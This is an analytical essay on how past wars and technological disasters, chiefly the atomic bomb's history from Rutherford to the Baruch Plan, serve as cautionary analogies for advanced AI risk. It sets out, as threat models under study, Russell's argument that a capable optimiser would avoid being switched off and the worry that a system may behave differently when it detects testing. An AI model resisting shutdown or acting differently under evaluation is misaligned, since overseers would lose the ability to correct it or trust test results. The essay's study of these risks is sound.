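# Past wars and technological disasters as cautionary tales about advanced AI

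## How a story from history becomes an argument about AI

A cautionary tale is an account of a past disaster or near-disaster told to warn against a present course of action. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) have relied on such tales almost since the field began. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* about the dangers of automation, using Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water but does not know the words that stop it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In September 2026, after weeks of new warnings from inside the AI companies, *This AI Panic Is Nothing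 New*, an article in The Nation, compared the present with the magazine's own coverage of the atomic bomb in 1945.

A source case is a historical event from which someone draws a lesson about AI. The atomic bomb is a favourite. Others are the outbreak of war in 1914, the Spanish conquests in the Americas, the Chernobyl accident and the fall of earlier civilisations. Most of these events are well documented, but the argument depends on why the lesson applies to AI, which people often leave unstated.

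Loss of control, a term that recurs in the warnings, is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect a technology they have built. *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, explains how a machine might bring this about. Russell starts from the fact that people give a system an objective but cannot write into it everything they care about. If the objective depends on only some of the things the system can influence, a system that optimises hard will often push the others to extremes, because nothing in the objective holds them back. For example, if a delivery scheduler's only objective is to minimise journey times, nothing in that objective protects fuel, drivers or pedestrians. Russell adds that almost any task goes better for a system that keeps running and commands more resources. A capable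 enough system would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off, even without malice or a wish to live. This argument is about optimisers in general, and how closely a given AI system fits it is a separate question.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. An existential catastrophe does not require loss of control, since a nuclear war could end civilisation even if every missile were launched under orders. Loss of control can also have minor consequences, such as a week of disruption at a company that loses control of a program. Concern about existential risk from AI is common among the people who work on it. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to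 outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it refers to change as new ones arrive. The word "frontier" suggests a comparison with open territory, where there is opportunity, danger and little law.

### The parts of a tale

A cautionary tale about AI has four parts: a historical case, a claim about what caused it, a claim that AI resembles it, and a lesson. An error in any one part can make the argument fail even if the other three are sound. For example, someone can get every date right and still be wrong about the cause. Even if a critic shows that the history is wrong, the worry about AI may still be justified.

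On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in the newspapers. While crossing Southampton Row in London, he saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work. In 2014 Russell used the story to argue against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had talked about AI in terms of centuries. Russell's point was that a new idea may overturn an expert's claim that something is impossible within hours. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) put it more sharply, saying that the official view went "from never to sixteen hours".

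Russell's source case is a confident denial that a discovery contradicted within a day. He attributes the error to famous physicists being "simply in denial" about where their subject led. He sees a likeness in AI, where many of his colleagues dismiss the problem of control with arguments he finds defensive and weak. He concludes that leading experts calling a danger impossible is weak evidence of safety, and that work on control should start early.

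The one-day gap in the source case is uncertain. It depends on the date of the walk, which Szilard (1968) did not give in *Reminiscences*, a transcript of taped interviews. The opening of Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, which the bookseller Powell's carries as *Chapter 1 Moonshine*, puts the idea on the morning of Tuesday 12 September. The historian Lisa Jardine points out in *A Point of View* that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one, he had the idea as soon as he read the report in *The Times*. In the other, it came to him in early October, after weeks of fretting in his hotel room and on the streets. Jardine prefers October, partly because Szilard also recalled a heavy cold that had kept him from the lecture, but she calls her choice surmise. Three weeks would still be quick, but the "sixteen hours" that people repeat may not be true.

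Other retellings are inaccurate too. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* describes Szilard as coming straight from Rutherford's lecture, but by his own account he only read about it. The error is small, but as one would expect, it makes the story neater by putting the two men in the same room.

Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, defends Rutherford's denial. He was discussing experiments that fired protons at nuclei. Both are positively charged and repel each other, so nearly all the protons miss. One that gets in may release more energy than it brought, but on average the experimenter puts in far more energy than comes out. His claim was correct for proton beams in 1933 and still is. Szilard's idea used the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932 and which nuclei do not repel because it has no charge.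 If an atom of some element split on absorbing one neutron and gave off two, those two could split two more atoms, and the next round would split four. After eighty doublings the number exceeds 10<sup>24</sup>, about as many atoms as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. The piece of material must be large enough that the neutrons do not escape first, which is the origin of the term critical mass.

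The defence is good, though incomplete. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* notes that the report in *The Times* also briefly mentioned using neutrons to transmute nuclei. In Szilard's *Reminiscences*, the editors quote a 1939 biography in which Rutherford says of atomic energy in general that people could not control it to any commercial value and were "not likely ever to be able to do so". So he was right about the method he was discussing but wrong in his forecast, which was more hedged than "moonshine" suggests.

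Rutherford's motive is even less clear. Backreaction quotes the historian of science John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford understood the prospects well and deliberately talked them down to postpone a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes a man who feared that nuclear energy might be released before the world had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's reading is an inference about Rutherford's private thoughts and should not be relied on. If it is correct, though, the story is about an expert who saw the danger and kept quiet about it, which completely changes the claimed cause and makes the lesson one about candour.

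Turning the idea into a device also took years. Szilard first hoped to use beryllium, because an incorrect published figure for the mass of helium made it look unstable. The physicists he approached showed no enthusiasm, and Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. *The atomic bomb* (2026) dates the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago, to 2 December 1942, more than nine years after the speech. Russell puts the delay before a demonstration at five or six years. That fits the 1939 experiments, in which Szilard saw uranium give off neutrons, better than it fits a working reactor.

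Russell also limits the comparison. He does not think AI could go from "never" to a working idea overnight, because it needs more than one breakthrough, but he argues that even five or six years would be too short to solve the problem of control. This claim is more careful than the one about sixteen hours, and it depends far less on what happened at the traffic light.

### Four ways to argue from the past

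The same events can support quite different arguments, and a speaker can slide from one to another without the audience noticing.

The most modest argument is that something happened once, so it can happen. Rutherford's remark shows that a leading authority can dismiss a technology that others go on to build. This kind of argument requires a true story and a description that fits both the old case and the new one. It refutes the claim that experts in a mature science do not make such mistakes, but achieves little if nobody has made that claim. It also goes wrong when the shared description is so loose that it fits everything. "Experts are sometimes mistaken", for example, applies to experts who warn about AI as well as those who reassure. Nor does the argument show how likely an event is, since something that can happen may happen only once in ten thousand tries.

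People who tell these stories seldom claim only that an outcome is possible; they usually argue that it is likely. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), an essay on Russell's book *Human Compatible*, opens with Arthur C. Clarke's First Law: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says that it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. The reviewer was half joking, and used the rule to suggest that readers should listen to Russell. Taken seriously, the rule implies that because such denials are usually wrong, a denial about advanced AI is probably wrong too.

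A claim of that kind needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often an outcome occurs. Here the class would have to contain all confident expert denials, including the correct ones. Physicists who dismissed perpetual-motion machines were right, but nobody tells stories about them. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be seen, remembered or told, and it means that a collection of famous blunders can't be used to estimate how often such denials are wrong.

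Some invented figures show how much depends on the missing count. Suppose a person gives a dangerous technology a 50% chance of being possible before hearing from any expert, and that experts deny 90% of impossible technologies and 30% of possible ones. After a denial, the chance that the technology is possible falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.90), or 25%, so the denial is useful evidence. If experts instead deny 80% of possible technologies, the chance falls only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.90), or about 47%, and the denial is almost no evidence. Rutherford's error is consistent with either set of figures. It shows only that experts deny some technologies that turn out to be possible, while Russell's lesson, that denial is weak evidence, requires that they deny a large share of them.

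A single case can support an argument if we understand what caused the outcome. One well-investigated air crash can justify grounding a fleet, because the investigators have found the faulty part and know which other aircraft carry it. The Nation uses the 1940s in this way. In October 1945 its editors judged that governments were moved more by fear of a possible enemy than by the more remote fear of atomic destruction. In 2026 the magazine argued that the same is true of companies and states that say they cannot slow down while others press ahead. This is called a race, meaning a competition in which each side moves faster than it thinks safe because it fears the other will get there first.

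An argument from a shared cause succeeds only if the cause produced the outcome in the historical case, is present now, and isn't blocked by anything in the new situation. Such arguments usually fail on the first condition. A historical event has many antecedents, and a teller who already has a lesson in mind can pick the one that suits it. For example, sources disagree about what led Szilard to the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard himself credited Rutherford's speech, while OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, credits the discovery of the neutron. Szilard's version makes a wonderful story, because in it an arrogant denial helped bring about the thing it denied. But if the discovery of the neutron prompted the idea, someone would probably have had it soon anyway.

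The last argument is based on the stakes. Russell wrote that the case for concern doesn't require proof that AI will end the world, only a convincing argument that the possibility is more than infinitesimal. This reasoning uses expected loss, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. If eight billion lives are at stake and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, the expected loss is eight million lives.

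A measure that costs *C* and lowers the chance of catastrophe by Δ*p* is worth taking when Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *C*. A story about the atomic bomb gives the listener a strong sense of the loss, *L*, but no information about Δ*p*. When *L* is enormous, almost any measure passes this test if someone can imagine it helping a little. Halting AI research passes, and so does speeding it up so that the most careful developer builds advanced AI first. Choosing between them requires evidence from elsewhere about which would lower the risk.

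In his essay, Russell appeals to the stakes, but he also argues from objectives and optimisation that the chance is more than infinitesimal. He uses the Rutherford story for a smaller purpose, to answer the objection that eminent people say it cannot happen. The story is a fair rebuttal, and becomes a bad argument only when someone treats it as evidence that AI is dangerous.

### Tests for an analogy

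Scholars have proposed several checks on reasoning by analogy. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials at Harvard how to use history, gave a practical one in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before acting on a precedent, they advised, officials should write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, then list its similarities to the past case and its differences from it. One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976, when officials with the 1918 pandemic in mind began a mass vaccination campaign against an epidemic that never came. The list of differences matters most, because people rarely look for differences once a comparison has caught on.

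Applied to Rutherford's remark, the method gives something like this:

| | Atomic energy in 1933 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness: eminent sceptics | Rutherford | Brooks in 2014, among others |
| Likeness: early warnings | H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs; the physicist Frederick Soddy | Decades of fiction; warnings from researchers |
| Difference: expert opinion | An official view that it could never happen, according to Russell | A large minority or more of surveyed researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster on the scale of extinction |
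| Difference: steps remaining | One key idea, then a suitable element | Several breakthroughs, in Russell's view in 2017 |
| Difference: support | Szilard could not interest physicists in a search through the elements | Huge economic value in more capable systems |
| Difference: the thing to control | A physical process with no objective | A system that may pursue an objective of its own |

The difference in expert opinion weakens the tale most, because a story about the worthlessness of unanimous denial is less relevant when so many AI experts aren't denying anything. The difference in support, however, makes AI look more worrying than atomic energy did, because a lack of money was one of the things that delayed Szilard. A critic who cites only the first difference, or a campaigner who cites only the second, gives an incomplete comparison.

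Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how American officials used analogies with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu to reason about Vietnam in 1965. Khong found that they used an analogy for six purposes: to define the situation, judge the stakes, suggest a course of action, and assess that course's chances of success, its morality and its dangers. They tended to choose a precedent for its surface resemblance and to keep it when colleagues pointed out where it did not fit.

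Khong's scheme shows that the Rutherford story also carries an assumption about the stakes of AI. The story is ostensibly about the reliability of experts, but every listener knows what happened at Hiroshima and so assumes the stakes are high before anyone has argued that they are. Lord Kelvin's disbelief in flying machines would make the same point about experts without frightening anyone. If a speaker would be unwilling to use Kelvin instead, then the speaker is relying on the bomb to suggest that AI is dangerous, and ought to defend that claim separately.

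The philosopher Paul Bartha sets the strictest test for such arguments in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He requires an explicit connection, in the source case, between the features the two cases share and the outcome, as well as reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it. For a forecast drawn from history, the connection is normally causal, so the shared features must be ones that produced the outcome, and similarities that played no part in it don't support the forecast, however many there are.

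Rutherford was as eminent as the sceptics about AI, but his eminence did not cause his error. The better-supported explanation is that he correctly judged that the methods he had could not produce useful power, then extended that verdict to methods nobody had yet thought of. This suggests a narrower lesson than Russell's, but a much sturdier one. A researcher may be right that current methods cannot produce a dangerous system, but that finding does not cover methods someone else might try next. It does not follow that anyone will find a better method soon, or at all. Physicists had to wait for the discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938, which Szilard could not have foreseen in 1933.

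The same episode can also support an even more modest argument. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) cites "moonshine" only to show how uncertain the prospects of nuclear power were at the time, and finds similar uncertainty about AI now. This analogy easily passes Bartha's test because the shared feature is only that informed people disagreed about an untried technology. But it doesn't favor either the optimists or the pessimists.

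### Comparisons with no event behind them

The atomic bomb is one of many things to which people compare AI. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 comparisons, sorted by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what side effects it has. The Regulatory Review summarises his argument in *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*. The list includes a brain, an alien, a parrot, a slave, the new electricity and a weapon of mass destruction. Very few of the entries are historical events, so the list is stronger evidence that people habitually describe AI through comparisons than that they habitually tell cautionary tales about it.

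The choice of analogy has practical effects. Someone who likens AI to nuclear weapons draws attention to proliferation and rivalry between states. Someone who likens it to a consumer product invites product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise while a system is still in development. Maas calls none of the 55 analogies wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and warns that presenting one hides the fact that others were available. This suggests a check that the lists of similarities and differences leave out. Someone who finds the Rutherford story compelling could try telling the story of electrification instead, and see whether their reasons for preferring one story are about AI.

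Many of the best-known comparisons come from myth and fiction. Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice, and Russell adds the genie in the lamp and King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. These stories aren't based on real events, so they cannot show that something is possible or how often it happens, but they can make a mechanism easy to grasp. Midas is a quick way to explain an objective that leaves out something its author cared about, though whether real machines have that flaw is an engineering question.

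Most popular stories, however, depict a different mechanism. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) complains that the public pictures the danger as the hostile machines of the film *Terminator*, a modern variation on the legend of the Golem. He says nearly all careful writers on the subject reject the idea of a robot uprising and worry instead about an indifferent system, which would harm people because its objective gives it no reason not to. Critics then attack the film's plot and believe they have answered the argument about indifference.

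The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, the essay that prompted Russell's, goes further and argues that the mythology itself does the damage. He sees the fear of superior machines as a version of the Frankenstein myth with a religious flavour, and thinks it distracts people from plain questions, such as how to stop cheap killer drones from spreading, whether people or software steer them. He has a point about drones, which would need regulating in any case. But an idea's origins have no bearing on its truth, and Lanier does not answer the argument about objectives. His proposal to concentrate on the device that does the physical harm also assumes that the software directing it makes little difference, which is the point in dispute.

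Fiction played a part in the history of the bomb. Szilard read Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. It impressed him, but he regarded it only as a novel. When he applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret because, he said, he had read Wells and knew what it would mean. The physics in the book was poor. Russell notes that Wells's bombs go on exploding for weeks. Still, the book prepared Szilard to recognise a danger when the real physics turned up. Wells dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, which was right or very nearly right. He also set the atomic war in 1956 and had a world government follow it.

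## The making of the atomic bomb and the failure to control it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the history of nuclear technology for guidance about AI. The years from 1933 to 1946 alone supply four stories that people tell as warnings: a campaign for secrecy, a calculation about whether a test could destroy the world, a project that continued after its original reason had gone, and a failed plan for international control. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, sees no reason to expect the next technology to follow the same course. He offers the bomb's history as a source of hints about dangers that people might otherwise overlook.

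### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard began trying to control the chain reaction almost as soon as he thought of it. The British Patent Office accepted his patent in March 1936, withheld it at his request and published it only in September 1949, according to Restricted Data, the blog of the historian Alex Wellerstein. In 1935 Szilard also proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries agree to share dangerous results only with each other. Using letters and interviews, Weart found in *Scientists with a secret* that the leading physicists in Britain were cool towards his campaign. They thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also disliked secrecy on principle and suspected he had taken out the patent to make money.

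The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 made the matter urgent, because splitting uranium might release the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. By late January 1939 Szilard was in New York, urging secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

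On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on fission, that he might later cable to ask for secrecy. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French supposed that Szilard had given up, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had reached the same result independently. Szilard recalled thinking on the night of the Columbia result that "the world was headed for grief", as OSTI recounts.

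The average number of neutrons released per fission was still unpublished. A chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus. Some neutrons escape and others are absorbed without causing fission, so each fission must release more than one. The Columbia group's estimate of about two made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 31 March Szilard and his friends cabled Paris with a scheme for keeping such figures private. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Fermi reluctantly went along with his colleagues. Niels Bohr doubted that the scheme would work but agreed to try it, and Patrick Blackett promised to support it.

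Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in the open exchange of results, and his team feared that if others published first they would lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they would have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. An American press release wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with their discovery, which made it look as if the secret was already out. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, well above the true figure of about 2.5. Within weeks physicists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments.

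Szilard's campaign for secrecy had more success in 1940. Fermi and a colleague had measured that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Szilard wanted the measurement kept secret. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of their group finally asked him not to publish. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption, got it wrong, and committed themselves to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. By that summer a committee of physicists, with no government involvement, was vetting all American papers on fission.

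In 2015 Katja Grace, who also led the survey of AI researchers, examined whether Szilard deserves his reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and reducing the risk. According to Hatz, she found that his campaign was a limited or ambiguous success at best. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her study, is more favourable. It credits Szilard with keeping many sensitive results out of print and probably slowing the German project in expectation, but adds that this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The two summaries are compatible, since he did restrict information and nobody can show that this changed the outcome. Even the graphite story is less decisive than it looks. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans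 appear not to have noticed.

The history suggests that difficult measurements and unobvious routes to a bomb, such as plutonium, are much easier to hide than ideas that several experts will soon have on their own. After the discovery of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week, so nobody could have kept that idea secret. Anyone who proposes to restrict publication of an AI result would therefore have to ask whether several competent groups are about to reach it anyway.

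Ord draws a harsher lesson from what happened once governments took over. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, gave Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, the British study that found a bomb feasible. The head of the American committee had meanwhile filed away his copy without showing it to his scientists, so Soviet intelligence may have had the findings slightly before the American scientists did. Later the physicist Klaus Fuchs sent detailed designs from Los Alamos, the main weapons laboratory. One Soviet estimate put the total material at 10,000 typewritten pages, and historians often say it saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

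Ord argues against the suggestion that developers should build more powerful AI first and work on safety just before it reaches human-level generality. Even if a company matched the security of Los Alamos, he says, key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years, rivals would be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time to spend on control. He concludes that safety research must proceed alongside work on more powerful AI. He acknowledges the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it could draw on networks of committed communists in an allied country. He replies that spying will probably remain effective for those who invest in it, which is a reasonable guess.

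Ord's own dates expose a gap in his argument. The Soviets had a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945 but did not test one until 1949. They also needed uranium, which was so scarce that the stocks they seized in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The Americans gained little time from secrecy and four years from the difficulty of building the bomb. Whether AI offers the same protection depends on what leaks. A rival who steals an idea still needs the computing power and engineers to use it, but a stolen trained model is a finished product, unlike Fuchs's papers. Ord's conclusion is therefore stronger for stolen models than for stolen ideas, although the atomic case supports it only for ideas.

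Neither Szilard nor Ord dwells on the harm secrecy can do. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the early politics of nuclear control for the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that secrecy can damage deliberation within organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. The unread copy of the MAUD report is a small example. Secrecy also tipped off Soviet physicists, who inferred in 1940 that America must be working on a bomb because the names of prominent scientists had vanished from the journals.

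### The calculation about the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. If it made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat more air and fuse more nuclei, until the fire spread around the world. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints in full a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, described the scene. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

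*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the fuller argument that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out in a secret report of 1946. Fusion in hot air produces energy at a rate *G*, and the air loses energy at a rate *L*, chiefly because fast electrons give off X-rays that escape. Both rates depend on the temperature. The reaction can spread only if *G* exceeds *L*, so the three men calculated the ratio *L*/*G*, which they called the safety factor, over a range of temperatures. They had no measurements of how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made a generous estimate from the size of the nuclei and allowed for the electrical repulsion between them. Even with this estimate, *L* always exceeded *G*. Experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that fusion was less likely than they had assumed.

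The surviving report dates from a year after the first test, codenamed Trinity, in New Mexico in July 1945. Wellerstein thinks the reasoning before the test was probably similar. He also points out that the report ends uneasily, allowing for "some other less simple mode of burning" that it had not considered and calling further work highly desirable. According to Restricted Data, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory settled the question in 1979. Igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

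The story is famous for a doubtful number. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine. Horgan reports from her article that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster as slightly less than one in three million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a letter that gives the figure as three in a million, which is about nine times higher. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes three in a million as a limit Compton set, with the project to continue only if the calculated risk was lower. Unlike an estimate, a limit can be chosen before anyone has calculated anything.

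Bethe rejected every version. He said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had not seen the calculations, and he wrote in 1976 that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." But he may have remembered the question as more settled than it had been. According to Time, he told a Senate committee soon after the war only that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In October 1945, Teller wrote that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller exaggerated the earlier doubt to make the hydrogen bomb look safe.

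Ord worries that the people doing the calculation worked in secret, had no outside reviewers, and wanted the bomb to work. His example of what can go wrong is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 5 megatons and got about three times that, which spread radioactive contamination over a much larger area than they had planned for. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a lithium-6 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it splits and produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers expected lithium-7 to do nothing useful, but a fast enough neutron breaks it up too, producing tritium and releasing another neutron. The lithium-7 ended up contributing more energy than the lithium-6.

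This matters because a calculated probability is reliable only if the calculation is sound. As an invented example, suppose the physicists had put the risk of ignition at one in three million, but there was a 1% chance of a serious flaw in their reasoning, in which case the true risk was one in a thousand. The total risk would then be about 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is thirty times the physicists' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. When experts report a very small risk, the possibility that they have missed something usually adds more risk than they report.

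Castle Bravo, however, is an imperfect match for the ignition problem. Its designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, whereas Teller's group wanted an upper bound and chose assumptions that overstated the chance of ignition. An ordinary error in the group's figures would therefore probably not have changed their conclusion. In both cases, the main danger was a reaction that nobody had thought of. Ord is right that the Castle Bravo error should lower our confidence in the 1945 reasoning about ignition, though perhaps by less than he suggests.

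In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI safety, called on AI companies to calculate a comparable probability of losing control of a highly capable system. But the risk of ignition was unusually easy to calculate. Air contains few elements, so the physicists could list the reactions that might sustain a fire. They could compare the energy produced with the energy lost, and they understood well how nuclei repel each other. AI researchers have no agreed list of the ways control might fail, and no law that requires two measurable quantities to balance. They can count failures in tests, but a system that can tell it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. A company that announced a risk of one in a million would be reporting a judgement, much like the answers to Grace's survey, even though the figure would look more precise.

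The demand still has some value if it makes companies write down why they think a system is safe, so that outsiders can look for an oversight like the one about lithium-7. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project could have appointed one team to argue against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, raised a similar concern in 1946, before an underwater test. He admitted that he was no nuclear physicist but found the argument for "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" exceedingly weak. His main fear was that the public would turn against science if it learned that scientists had been careless. The need for independent checking is a sounder lesson for AI than Compton's number, because it does not depend on the physics.

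### Carrying on without a German bomb

Many of the scientists joined the project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose 1940 memorandum started the British effort, argued that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon and that the best response was to threaten retaliation. Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious and that some German had very probably had it too. Ord considers this fear reasonable. Germany had started early and could have afforded the work, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than America spent on the bomb. In April 1942 its physicists showed that an experimental reactor gave off more neutrons than it took in, three months before the Americans did.

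But the German physicists never made the case for a much larger programme, an accident destroyed their prototype, and they never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. Although fear of Germany was the main reason for the American and British programmes, Ord finds that the Allies did very little spying on the German one until after the Normandy landings of June 1944. American agents then went ahead of the advancing troops to find out how far the Germans had got, and by the end of the year the Allies knew that there was no German bomb to race against.

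Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission, left the project at that point, but nearly everyone else stayed. He campaigned against nuclear weapons for much of the rest of his life and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Albert Einstein, who had signed Szilard's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the bomb, said after the war that if he had known the Germans would fail to build one, "I would have done nothing."

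The usual lesson is that a large project builds up momentum and outlasts the reason for it. The spending is consistent with this: America spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before its major commitment of September 1942, and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Roughly two-thirds of the labour went into building the plants rather than running them, so by late 1944 much of the cost could not be recovered and the bomb was within reach. Ord also describes a timetable designed to finish the bomb before the war ended by other means, which makes little sense if the only purpose was to deter Germany.

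Besides momentum, the war with Japan may explain why scientists kept working on the bomb. The war went on until August 1945, and a weapon that might end it was a reason to continue, whether or not it was a good one. Someone who joined because of Germany could have chosen to stay because of Japan. Rotblat's departure shows that a scientist could decide to leave, but those who stayed had not necessarily stopped thinking about whether they should.

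In July 1945 Szilard circulated a petition asking the government to give Japan an informed chance to surrender and to weigh the danger of an arms race before using the bomb. Many people signed it at Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, until the military stopped the petition, saying it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. The Nuclear Museum quotes Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, who liked the idea but felt the military had decided to use the bomb "no matter what".

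An opinion piece in Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence, and so a heavy moral responsibility for what AI becomes. The record supports this much better for the start of the project than for the end. Szilard got Roosevelt's attention in 1939. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew to America in 1941 to ask why nobody had answered the MAUD report, and helped bring about the huge effort that followed. By 1945 there were far more scientists involved and they had been proved right about the physics, yet they could not change how the government used the bomb. Even Szilard's early success was partial, since Grace found that the committee Roosevelt set up after the letter does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

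AI companies often justify their work as Frisch did, by saying that somebody less careful would otherwise get there first. The German case suggests asking them how they know what their rivals are doing, since the Allies raced for years with poor information, and what they would do if those rivals dropped out. A company that means what it says could name in advance the evidence that would persuade it to slow down. The Manhattan Project scientists had no such commitment in late 1944, and each had to decide alone whether to continue. The outbreak of war in 1914 better illustrates how races begin and why they are hard to leave.

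### The Baruch Plan and the calls of 2026

In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and invite it to share in controlling it, before suspicion set in. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill dismissed the idea. Ord notes that telling the Soviets would have given away little, because their spies were already passing them the secrets.

After Hiroshima, international control of atomic energy moved quickly from a fringe idea to official policy. In March 1946 the American government published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Oppenheimer largely wrote. The report chiefly argued that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, because the same mines and plants serve both power stations and bombs. It therefore proposed that an international authority control the raw materials and carry out all the dangerous activities itself, leaving only safe ones to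 nations. If inspectors then found a state enriching uranium, they would not have to guess its intentions, because enrichment itself would be a violation.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept the authority but added penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing stocks destroyed first. The order mattered because Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and uranium to a body it could not outvote while the United States still held the only bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before there were controls to check that other countries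 were complying.

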